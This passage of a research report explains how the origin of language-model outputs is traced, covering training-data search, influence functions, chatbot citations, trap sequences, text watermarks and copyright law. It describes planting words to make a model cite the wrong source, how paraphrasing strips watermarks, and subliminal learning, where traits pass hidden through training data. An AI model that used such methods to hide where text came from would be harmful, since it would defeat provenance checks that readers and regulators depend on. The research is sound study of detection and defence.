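The search is fast because the institute sorts the data in advance. Its index lists every position in the training text, sorted in dictionary order by the text that follows each position. To find the longest match that starts at a given word of the reply, the tool looks up where the reply from that word onward would fall in this order. The longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries, so a single lookup is enough. The tool does this for every starting point in parallel and drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

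It then keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, about 23 for a typical reply of 458 tokens. For each match it fetches up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard text-search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

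GPT-4o rated the documents for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. The first document shown averaged 1.82, and the top five averaged 1.50. About 63% of the first documents scored 2 or 3, meaning they were at least on the right topic. A human expert who rated an earlier version gave similar scores, 1.90 and 1.43. These ratings don't measure whether the model learned anything from the documents. In one example, the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" was matched to Hobbit fan fiction. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the output or a citation for it.

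Like other exact-matching tools, OLMoTrace struggles with reworded material. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on code snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind another method on snippets longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables. Renaming leaves only short unchanged fragments, which occur in many programs.

The method needs the complete training data. A company that keeps its data private could run the same search internally, but outsiders can use it only on fully open models such as OLMo.

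### Estimating what a document changed

The direct way to measure a document's effect on an output is to retrain the model without the document and see how the output's probability changes. Doing this for every document would require billions of training runs. Influence functions, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces to classical statistics, estimate that change from a single trained model.

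They use gradients. A text's gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how fast the model's loss on that text would change if the parameter increased slightly. If the gradients of a document and an output point in similar directions, training on the document also makes the output more probable. The influence of a document z on an output q is:

influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In words, this is the output's gradient times the inverse of the curvature times the document's gradient. The curvature H, called the Hessian, is a table of how each entry of the average gradient changes as each parameter changes. It matters because the rest of the training data holds some parameters firmly in place, and removing one document barely moves those. For a training set of n documents:

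increase in the loss on q if z is removed ≈ influence / n

Giving the document more weight has the opposite effect. Loss is the negative logarithm of probability, so raising the loss by 0.1 cuts the output's probability by about 10%.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. The formula also handles only one document at a time. If ten documents state the same fact, removing any one may change almost nothing, even though removing all ten would make the model forget it.

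### Three documents about a composer

Suppose that a model with only two parameters learned from ten documents. When asked where the invented composer Ilona Varga was born, it gives "Budapest" a probability of 60%. The gradient of that answer is (4, 2), and the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. Three of the documents are:

| Document | Gradient | Influence | Estimated probability of "Budapest" without it |
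|---|---|---|---|
| A: a biography that says "Ilona Varga was born in Budapest" | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.6 | 57% |
| B: a list of Hungarian composers born in Budapest, without Varga | (1, 0.8) | 2.6 | 46% |
| C: a long history of Budapest's trams | (2, −0.9) | 0.2 | 59% |

For B, the influence is (4 × 1)/4 + (2 × 0.8)/1 = 2.6. Removing B would raise the loss by about 0.26 and so lower the probability from 60% to 60% × e^−0.26, or about 46%.

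A word search would return A, the only one of the three that states the fact. But B has more than four times as much influence as A, because the model relies on a general association between Hungarian composers and Budapest. The biography's publisher would care about A. A developer who wanted the model to stop giving this answer would achieve little by deleting A alone.

### Making the estimate affordable

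For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has 64 quintillion entries, so every practical method simplifies it. Gradient similarity, the simplest method, leaves it out. In the example, multiplying the gradients without the curvature gives scores of 1.8 for A, 5.6 for B and 6.2 for C, so C, the history of the trams, ranks first.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran into the same problem with a real model. Their raw gradient products tended to pick out long, irrelevant passages, and scaling every gradient to the same magnitude helped a great deal. Their method, TrackStar, also compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. They stored gradients for 365 million passages, which took up 87 terabytes but could be reused for every new question.

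K-FAC approximates the curvature one layer at a time, using two much smaller matrices for each layer. In theory it is closer to the true Hessian than the other two. Sindlinger and colleagues compared all three and found K-FAC the most consistent, although TrackStar did slightly better on facts.

Representation similarity takes less computation and doesn't use gradients. It runs the document and the output through the model and compares the internal activations. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested it in *DATE-LM* on tracing facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It ranked 62.5% of the supporting documents in its top 50, almost the same as gradient similarity's 62.6%. But it did badly in two later tests described below, so a good result on one model and task may not carry over to another.

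### Checking by retraining

An influence score is a prediction, and researchers can test it by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports that one such test took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even with small models. Training is also partly random, so a single retrained model may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the removed documents.

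Another check is to train many models on different subsets of the data and see whether the scores predict which subsets make an output more likely. *STRIDE* (2026) describes such a test with 256 subsets and models of up to 1.38 billion parameters. Scores based on shared words or on internal representations had correlations below 0.1 with the real effects. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates also corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

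### Influential passages that don't state the fact

Chang and colleagues ran the largest published comparison to date. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text, then used TrackStar and BM25 to search all of it for passages behind 5,415 facts. BM25 put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, and TrackStar did so for 51.5%.

The researchers also report the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a fact 1 point if the top passage states it, 1/2 if the first passage to state it is ranked second, and so on. TrackStar averaged 0.338, so the passage it ranked as most influential stated the fact for at most 34% of the facts. These figures depend on an automatic judge that made mistakes on more than one passage in ten, and they include 1,592 facts that the model got wrong.

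Some of the top passages could plausibly be the basis for a guess. The top passage for the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany was a record listing for an orchestra in Amsterdam. The one for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died was about a professor also called Alemayehu. Others look like plain errors, such as a gaming podcast for the city where Cadillac was founded.

To check that TrackStar's passages affected the model, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on each. The probability of the right answer rose by an average of 2.11 percentage points, against 0.83 for BM25's passages. The test favours TrackStar, because a training step moves the parameters along the passage's gradient, which is what TrackStar compares. It also measures a passage's effect on the finished model, which may differ from its effect during the original training.

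Sindlinger and colleagues had better evidence about the original training, though from much smaller models. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on a copy of Wikipedia without the sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that named only one part if that name was fairly rare. The full model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested, and the filtered model failed on only 261 of those. The test was multiple choice, so some of the filtered model's correct answers were probably guesses.

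For the 261 facts that did depend on the missing sentences, the researchers examined the ten sentences with the highest K-FAC scores. Only 19% mentioned both parts of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. Some of those single mentions may have mattered, since the filter had also removed many of them. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which the documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

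### When a simple text search does as well

The comparison between text search and gradient methods depends heavily on how many words the question shares with the right documents.

| Test | Text search (BM25) | Best gradient-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten (Chang and colleagues) | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Share of the top ten sentences with the right use of words such as "himself" (Sindlinger and colleagues) | 100% | 30% |
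| Share of supporting documents in the top 50, after changes to the names (Jiao and colleagues) | 31% | 63% |

For the last row, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting documents with related ones, such as Google for Microsoft, to reduce the overlap. In their earlier tests without this change, BM25 often performed best. They found no method best at every task.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated why gradient methods fail. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which training documents contained each one. When the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, the share that the TRAK method recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%, and the share recovered by a method related to K-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question reduced TRAK's share to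 almost zero. Representation similarity performed poorly throughout. BM25 did well in all the tests, but the invented facts contained unique names, which made their documents easy to find by word search.

Much of the trouble came from the loss. If p is the probability the model gives to a token, then:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p / (1 − p)]

Once the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the factor is 0.01, so the words from which the model best learned a fact can have almost no gradient left. Averaging over a long document weakens the signal further. Yu and colleagues used the alternative loss on the right of the equation and scored each document by its ten strongest tokens. Recall on the invented facts rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

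They then tested the changes on a separate set of real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. With the relative of K-FAC, the loss of accuracy grew from 30% to 46%. This is an improvement, but the model still kept most of its accuracy on these facts.

A sensible investigation starts with a text search, because anyone can inspect the matching words. Influence scores can then suggest documents that the search missed. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, so an expert should report the results of every method they tried. Influence scores are also a poor basis for payment or blame, including under proposals for a legal right to attribution.

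### Citations that chatbots write

Many chatbots now search the web and attach links to their answers. These links are much easier to check than influence scores, but they are often wrong.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with citations. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of citations where the page supported the claim ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

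More searching made the citations less accurate. As the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls rose from 2 to 150, its share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%.

The scoring was strict because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which lowers a model's score if the citation was meant only for the last one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other tests, one with accuracies of 78% to 94% and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the cited sources failed to support one in nine claims in the short summaries above Google's search results.

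For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries also assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, and Gemini did worst.

### Why a citation is not a causal account

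Even an accurate citation may name a page that had no effect on the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model already has the answer from training, so it can write "Berlin" and then cite any retrieved page that agrees. A reader who checks the link will find support for the claim, even though the model would have given the same answer without that page.

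In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a model can be made to cite the wrong passage. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model five passages and had it cite one for each sentence of its answer. Then they copied four words from one sentence into a passage the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary.

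The citation moved to the altered passage for 9–15% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. This shows that shared wording alone can cause a passage to be cited, but the percentages are not error rates for ordinary use, where nobody plants words. Three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall.

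An investigator with access to the system can run a small version of the retraining test by removing the cited page from the material the model received and repeating the question several times. If the answer disappears, it probably depended on that page. If it stays, the model may have relied on another page or on its training, and the citation alone can't show which.

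## Marking content so that its origin can be traced

Every tracing method described so far starts with content that nobody prepared for tracing. The owner of a text, the provider of a model or the maker of a camera can also put a mark in content beforehand and look for it later. What a mark identifies depends on who placed it:

| Mark | Who places it | What finding it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Planted sequence | The owner of a text, before publishing it | A model trained on the text or a copy of it |
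| Watermark | The provider of a model, while the model generates text | The model probably chose many of the words |
| Signed metadata | The program or camera that saves a file | Which program or device signed the file |

### Planted sequences

The owner of a text can plant passages in it to catch developers who train on it, much as mapmakers once drew fake streets to catch rivals who copied their maps. But a model may never output the planted text, so the owner has to test for a statistical trace of it.

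The test depends on a random draw. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The publisher draws the number from the billion possible ones, records the draw and publishes the article. When a developer later releases a model, the publisher measures the model's loss on the real number and on the numbers it could have drawn instead, and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the real number, nothing distinguishes that number from the others, and it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If the publisher flags the model only when the real number is among the k lowest, then:

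false positive rate ≤ k / number of sequences in the draw

If a publisher flags a model only when the publisher's real number ranks in the top 1,000 out of a billion, the false-positive rate is at most one in a million. A publisher who can't test a billion numbers can compare the real one with 9,999 random alternatives and flag the model only if the real one ranks first, which gives a false-positive rate of one in 10,000.

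The bound holds whatever else the developer trained on, because the randomness comes from the publisher's draw. Ordinary membership tests have no such guarantee.

The publisher must be able to prove that it drew the number before publishing the article, perhaps by depositing a fingerprint of the record with a third party. If other sites copy the article with its number, the test can't show whose copy the developer used, but the publisher can narrow down the source by giving each licensee a version with a different number.

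### How much repetition a trap needs

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) tried the ranking test on BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The model's training data already included forum posts containing file fingerprints such as SHA-256 hashes, which look random. They treated each hash as if someone had planted it and compared it with freshly drawn random strings. At a false positive rate of about 5%, they could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the training data. Longer strings worked better because averaging the loss over more tokens makes it vary less among the comparison strings. One 128-character hash that occurred only 12 times scored ten standard deviations away from the random strings.

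Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, got much weaker results from a controlled experiment. They inserted a different trap sequence into each of 7,500 public-domain books before CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained. They then tested whether comparing the model with a reference model could distinguish the planted sequences from similar unplanted ones. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

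| Length of trap | Repeated 10 times | Repeated 100 times | Repeated 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Even the best result is too weak to support an accusation about one book. It still improved on two existing membership tests, which had AUCs of only 0.51 and 0.52 on books without traps. Traps with more surprising wording worked better, with an AUC of about 0.8 for the most surprising and 0.65 for the least.

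Differences between the models probably explain much of the gap between the two studies' results. BLOOM has about 135 times as many parameters as CroissantLLM and trained on about an eighth as much text. In smaller experiments, Wei and colleagues found that planted strings become easier to detect as models grow and harder as the training data grows.

A trap of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times is about as long as the average book in the experiment, so a novelist can't use one without ruining the novel. But a news site could spread the copies over thousands of pages, in parts of each page that a web crawler collects but readers don't see. A developer that deletes repeated passages from its training data might delete the trap too. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tests a possible solution, which is to plant slightly different versions of the trap instead of exact copies.

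Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, plant passages about an invented person or thing instead of random strings. These passages are harder to filter out because they look like ordinary text. The content's owner can test whether a chatbot was trained on them by asking it about the invented subject. A newspaper could hardly use this method in its articles, because it would be publishing false information.

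### Watermarking with a secret list of tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a watermark that a provider can add as a model generates text. Before the model picks each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies the odds of picking a green token by e^δ. The lists change with each new token, so the watermark doesn't favour the same words throughout.

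Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely to come next, and only "grey" is green. With δ = 1, the probability of "grey" rises from 50% to 73%. But if a red token has a 99% probability, the same δ raises the probability of a green one only from 1% to about 2.7%. A watermark therefore shows up mainly where several next words are plausible.

A detector with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens without running the model. If G of T tokens are green and the green list covers a share γ of the vocabulary, the score is:

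z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number in unmarked text. Suppose 130 of a passage's 200 tokens are green, and the green list covers half the vocabulary. Chance would produce about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50 ≈ 7.1, so z = 30/7.1 ≈ 4.2. A passage of 100 tokens with the same share of green tokens scores only 3.0, because a shorter passage contains less evidence.

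A threshold of z = 4 should produce about three false positives in 100,000 unmarked texts, so a system that checked a million essays written by people would wrongly flag about 30. The true number may be higher, because the calculation assumes that each token matches independently of the others, and a repeated phrase can repeat the same accidental matches. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also points out that the z-score is an approximation and produces more false positives than the formula predicts.

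### SynthID-Text

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 with SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. For a three-round tournament, it draws eight candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. In each round, it uses the key and the last four tokens to give every remaining candidate a new value of 0 or 1. It then pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher value from each pair, breaking ties at random. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

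Suppose the model gives "grey" and "overcast" a probability of 50% each, and a single round chooses between two draws. If "grey" has the value 1 and "overcast" has 0, "grey" wins unless both draws are "overcast", so its probability is 75%. With the values reversed, it is 25%, and with equal values it is 50%. Over all possible keys, "grey" still wins half the time, so on average the watermark doesn't change the model's probabilities. But the winning token has an average value of 0.625, compared with 0.5 for a token chosen without the watermark.

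The detector recomputes the values for each token in a text and averages them over all rounds. A high average suggests that the text is watermarked. The researchers mostly used 30 rounds, which leave more evidence in each token than fewer rounds would. They skipped the watermark whenever a four-token context recurred in a response, because repeating the same bias can make a model write in loops.

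Google tested the watermark on about 20 million Gemini responses. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by no more than 0.02% between marked and unmarked responses, which was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that users didn't notice a drop in quality, although nobody outside Google could check it.

### What a detected watermark shows

Anthropic began watermarking new Claude models in August 2026 with a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a positive result means Claude was probably involved, but doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person could test positive if Claude cleaned it up.

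Anthropic says the mark doesn't identify the user. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that outsiders can't check this. A provider that gave each customer a different key could trace a text to an account by trying each key. The published SynthID-Text method doesn't use per-customer keys, but only an audit of a provider's keys could rule them out.

Outsiders also have trouble establishing whether a model is watermarked. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) first tried ten versions of a published test on Claude Fable 5.1 and found no sign of a watermark. A redesigned test had the model write a 40-digit number, in which only the last digit varied, and then choose one of four fruits. A keyed watermark should make the model choose the same fruit more often after a given number, across many different sentences.

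On Fable, the share of responses with the most common fruit varied by 57 percentage points between numbers. On two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked, it varied by seven and 12 points. After Anthropic listed one of these, Sonnet 5, as marked, the variation rose from 12 points to 47, with a pattern close to Fable's. This is fairly strong evidence of a shared watermark. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the numbers, so the test was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. The share also varied by 59 points on an open model with no watermark, while Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic by then listed as marked too, showed almost no change.

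An editor who wants a firm answer needs the provider's detector. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the company's detector as a private preview open to eligible groups, including media organisations, fact-checkers, researchers and law enforcement. Other providers use their own keys, and no shared service checks a text for every provider's mark.

### Signed metadata

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an open standard for recording where a file came from. A camera, image editor or AI product attaches a record of what it did and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record hasn't changed since it was signed. The record also contains a fingerprint of the content, so the check fails if someone moves the record to a different picture.

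A valid signature is stronger evidence than a watermark score because a file practically never has one by chance. But it is evidence only of what the signer recorded. If someone gives Claude a stolen chart to convert into another format, the new file can carry a valid credential showing that Claude processed it.

Signed metadata is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the content, not in it. Copying a paragraph from a document or taking a screenshot of it leaves the metadata behind, and a program that converts or re-saves a file may not copy the metadata to the new file. A text watermark survives copying because the pattern is in the words themselves. Nemecek and colleagues note that after a file has been edited, its metadata and text watermark may contradict each other.

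### How much editing a watermark survives

Even unedited watermarked text can be hard to detect. Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, at a false positive rate of 1%. The detector caught 39% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens and 56–59% of those of 400 tokens. At 200 tokens, a positive result multiplies the odds that the text is watermarked by 39, while a negative result reduces them by only about 40%.

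On code, the AUC was 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other, barely better than chance. There was so little room for variation that 25–31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. A software maintainer can therefore learn very little from this test. Google and Anthropic may use stronger settings or better detectors, but neither has published the details outsiders would need to check.

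Light editing damages watermarks much less than rewriting does. *ByteMark* (2026) reports that detectors for SynthID-Text and three other watermarks still had AUCs above 0.95 after researchers randomly deleted about 15% of the words or inserted 15% more tokens. The models in these tests were continuing web text, which probably gave them more freedom in word choice than the question-answering models that Nemecek and colleagues tested. *ByteMark* also warns that a high AUC after editing doesn't guarantee many detections at a threshold set on unedited text.

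Paraphrasing is much more damaging. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 SynthID-Text passages that the detector had recognised. The detector had recognised only 20% of the marked passages before paraphrasing, so these marks were probably weak. The paper also cites 2025 measurements in which a detector still recognised about 50% of passages after paraphrasing and 23% after translation.

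Longer texts can tolerate more editing before their z-score falls to a given level. If an editor's changes reduce the green tokens in the earlier example from 130 to 115, the score falls from 4.2 to 2.1. A passage four times as long with the same share of green tokens as the edited text would score 4.2.

Newer watermarks are designed to be easier to detect after text is reworded or translated. *TTMark* (2026) describes a method that spreads the watermark over pairs of tokens. When a model rephrased 30% of each passage, the method detected 13.3 percentage points more of the passages than SynthID-Text alone, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Another approach ties the watermark to the text's meaning. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) reports that its method was the strongest tested after translation into German and French. For paraphrases,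 the best method at a 1% false positive rate depended on whether the researchers set the detection threshold using human writing or unmarked model output, so a provider's choice of comparison texts can affect its results.

### Why no watermark can survive every change

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that "strong" watermarking is impossible under certain assumptions. A watermark is strong if nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the content's quality.

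The argument is that a detector must rarely flag unwatermarked text, so it can treat only a small share of the good answers to a request as marked. Most requests have many good answers, and someone who can keep changing an answer without making it worse will eventually reach an unmarked one, even without the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

The proof assumes that the person can judge whether a changed version is as good as the original, and that they can produce changes varied enough to reach most of the other good answers. The first assumption may fail for a long technical report that the person doesn't understand. The second may fail for a text with only a few acceptable wordings, but such a text can't hold much of a watermark. The researchers expect both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve. They removed three existing text watermarks with only a small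 loss of quality.

Watermarks can still be useful despite this result, because many people who pass on a model's text never try to hide where it came from, and the proof doesn't show that removal is always easy. But a provider can't truthfully promise that its watermark will survive every rewrite, and a missing watermark is poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

### Traces of watermarked text in other models

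A watermark can also leave a trace in a model trained on marked text. This student model picks up some of the preference that the teacher model, which produced the text, has for the tokens the watermark favours, and someone with the teacher's key can test for that preference. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) compares this to radioactive contamination. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that the test gave p-values below 10^−5 even when only 5% of the student's fine-tuning text was watermarked.

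The strength of the trace depends on how robust the watermark is, how much of the training text carries it, and how the developer fine-tunes the student. The researchers found that training on another model's output is hard to detect in realistic conditions without a watermark. A positive result applies to the student model as a whole, so it doesn't show that the student wrote a particular article.

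A student model trained on a teacher's watermarked text sometimes learns the watermark so well that its own text tests positive. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that this happens with several kinds of watermark, although subtle ones require much more training text. A detector could then attribute the student's text to the teacher, which someone could exploit to damage a provider's reputation. The student stopped producing the watermark after further training on normal text.

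A fainter trace of a watermark may remain after a model trained on marked data is trained further on unmarked data. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a test that owners can use to detect training on a dataset they watermarked before release. In one experiment, further training on 2.94 million unmarked samples raised the p-value from about 10^−94 to 10^−36, which is weaker evidence but still far below any normal significance threshold. Numbers this small depend heavily on the test's assumptions, so the size of the change is more informative than either number. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) uses watermarked rephrasings in a similar way and reports significant results for paper abstracts and blog articles.

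These results are encouraging for tracing one round of distillation. But a trace would have to survive every round of training in the longer chains for which Mukherjee and Chang propose a new legal doctrine.

### Subliminal learning

Models can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. The data contained no mention of cats, yet a student model fine-tuned on it sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and gave answers such as "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

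They found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to the LoRA method of fine-tuning. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily test that explanation on the GPT models.

If a student model acquires a trait through subliminal learning, searching its training data for text about the trait won't find the source. A trait such as a preference for cats is also poor evidence of where the data came from, because many unrelated models might share it. Subliminal learning provides neither the secret key nor the known false positive rate of a watermark test.

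### Marking laws in December 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect that the content is artificial. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*) came into force on 27 July 2026 and gave older systems more time. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026), systems placed on the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date, while older ones had until 2 December. Both dates have passed, so the duty now covers old and new systems.

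The Act doesn't require a permanent mark. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) note in *Watermarking* that the Act takes account of technical feasibility, cost, the type of content and the state of the art. They propose that providers certify a watermark's performance before launch, issue signed detector reports and recalibrate the detector as conditions change. An auditor could then check a specific claim, such as the detection rate for 400-token passages after light editing.

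About 190 organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking. It accepts watermarks as one method and commits signatories to providing detection systems. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the code doesn't set up a shared detector or specify how providers must calibrate their own. Text that has passed through two companies' models may therefore need two separate checks, and the second model may have erased the first one's mark.

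The digest in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes rules for images, video and audio made by publicly accessible generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. The law doesn't cover text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) reports that the first duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in the content, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool.

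From 1 January 2027, *California Assembly Bill 853* will require large online platforms to check content for standard provenance data. Makers of cameras and other recording devices must let users include a hidden disclosure in what they record, starting with devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028.

Neither law requires a model to record the source of material that a user supplies. A provider can comply fully by marking a rewritten article as AI-generated, even if the rewrite omits the original reporter's name.

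## What the evidence proves in law

A test can correctly answer a question that the court doesn't have to decide. A newspaper may prove that a developer trained on its archive and still lose because the training was lawful. A programmer may show that a tool printed her code without her name, only to learn that she sued under the wrong statute. Copyright cases about models mostly come down to four questions:

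| Legal question | Evidence that helps | What the evidence may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer copy the work for training? | The developer's records; a planted sequence; extraction of a long passage | Whether the copying was lawful |
| Does the model contain a copy? | Extraction; the exact probability of a passage | Whether the law counts stored text as a copy |
| Is the output a copy? | Comparison with the work; the session log | Who made the copy, and whether an exception applies |
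| Did someone remove the credits? | An original with its notice; code or logs that show the removal | What the person knew or intended |

Because of its error rates, a membership test can at most support other evidence on the first question. An influence score doesn't directly answer any of the four questions.

### Copying in training

A copyright owner who sues in the United States may not need to test the model, because the court can order the developer to hand over its records. Sometimes the developer admits the copying. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges training Claude on the song lyrics in dispute. The parties then argue about fair use, a defence that allows some copying without a licence. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

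In June 2025, Judge William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was fair use, but he did not excuse the pirated copies that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. The parties then proposed a $1.5 billion settlement. Mukherjee and Chang recount that the judge demanded a final list of the works it covered and asked what documents authors would need to support a claim. The claims depended on which files Anthropic had downloaded, and no test of Claude could have established that.

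In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but only because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence that Meta's Llama models harmed the market for their books. Alsup had given no weight to the threat of competing machine-written books, which he compared to the threat from schoolchildren who learn to write well, but Chhabria thought a flood of such books could decide a case. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) quotes his remark that it was "hard to imagine" how training a model that could produce them on copyrighted books could be fair. An author who relies on Chhabria's reasoning needs sales data at least as much as extraction results.

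Earlier in 2025, a Delaware judge had rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which used headnotes from the legal database Westlaw to build a rival research tool. That case involved a direct competitor and a source the court could identify, and few disputes about general-purpose models have both.

### The song lyrics hearings

The next ruling on training may come in *Concord v. Anthropic*, which music publishers filed in October 2023 over the lyrics to 499 songs. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*, the court approved an agreement in January 2025 that requires Anthropic to keep safeguards against reproducing lyrics. Judge Eumi Lee refused a preliminary injunction in March 2025 because money could compensate for any harm.

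The publishers have asked Lee to rule, without a trial, that both the training and Claude's outputs infringed their copyrights. Anthropic wants her to judge the training separately from the outputs and argues that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces.

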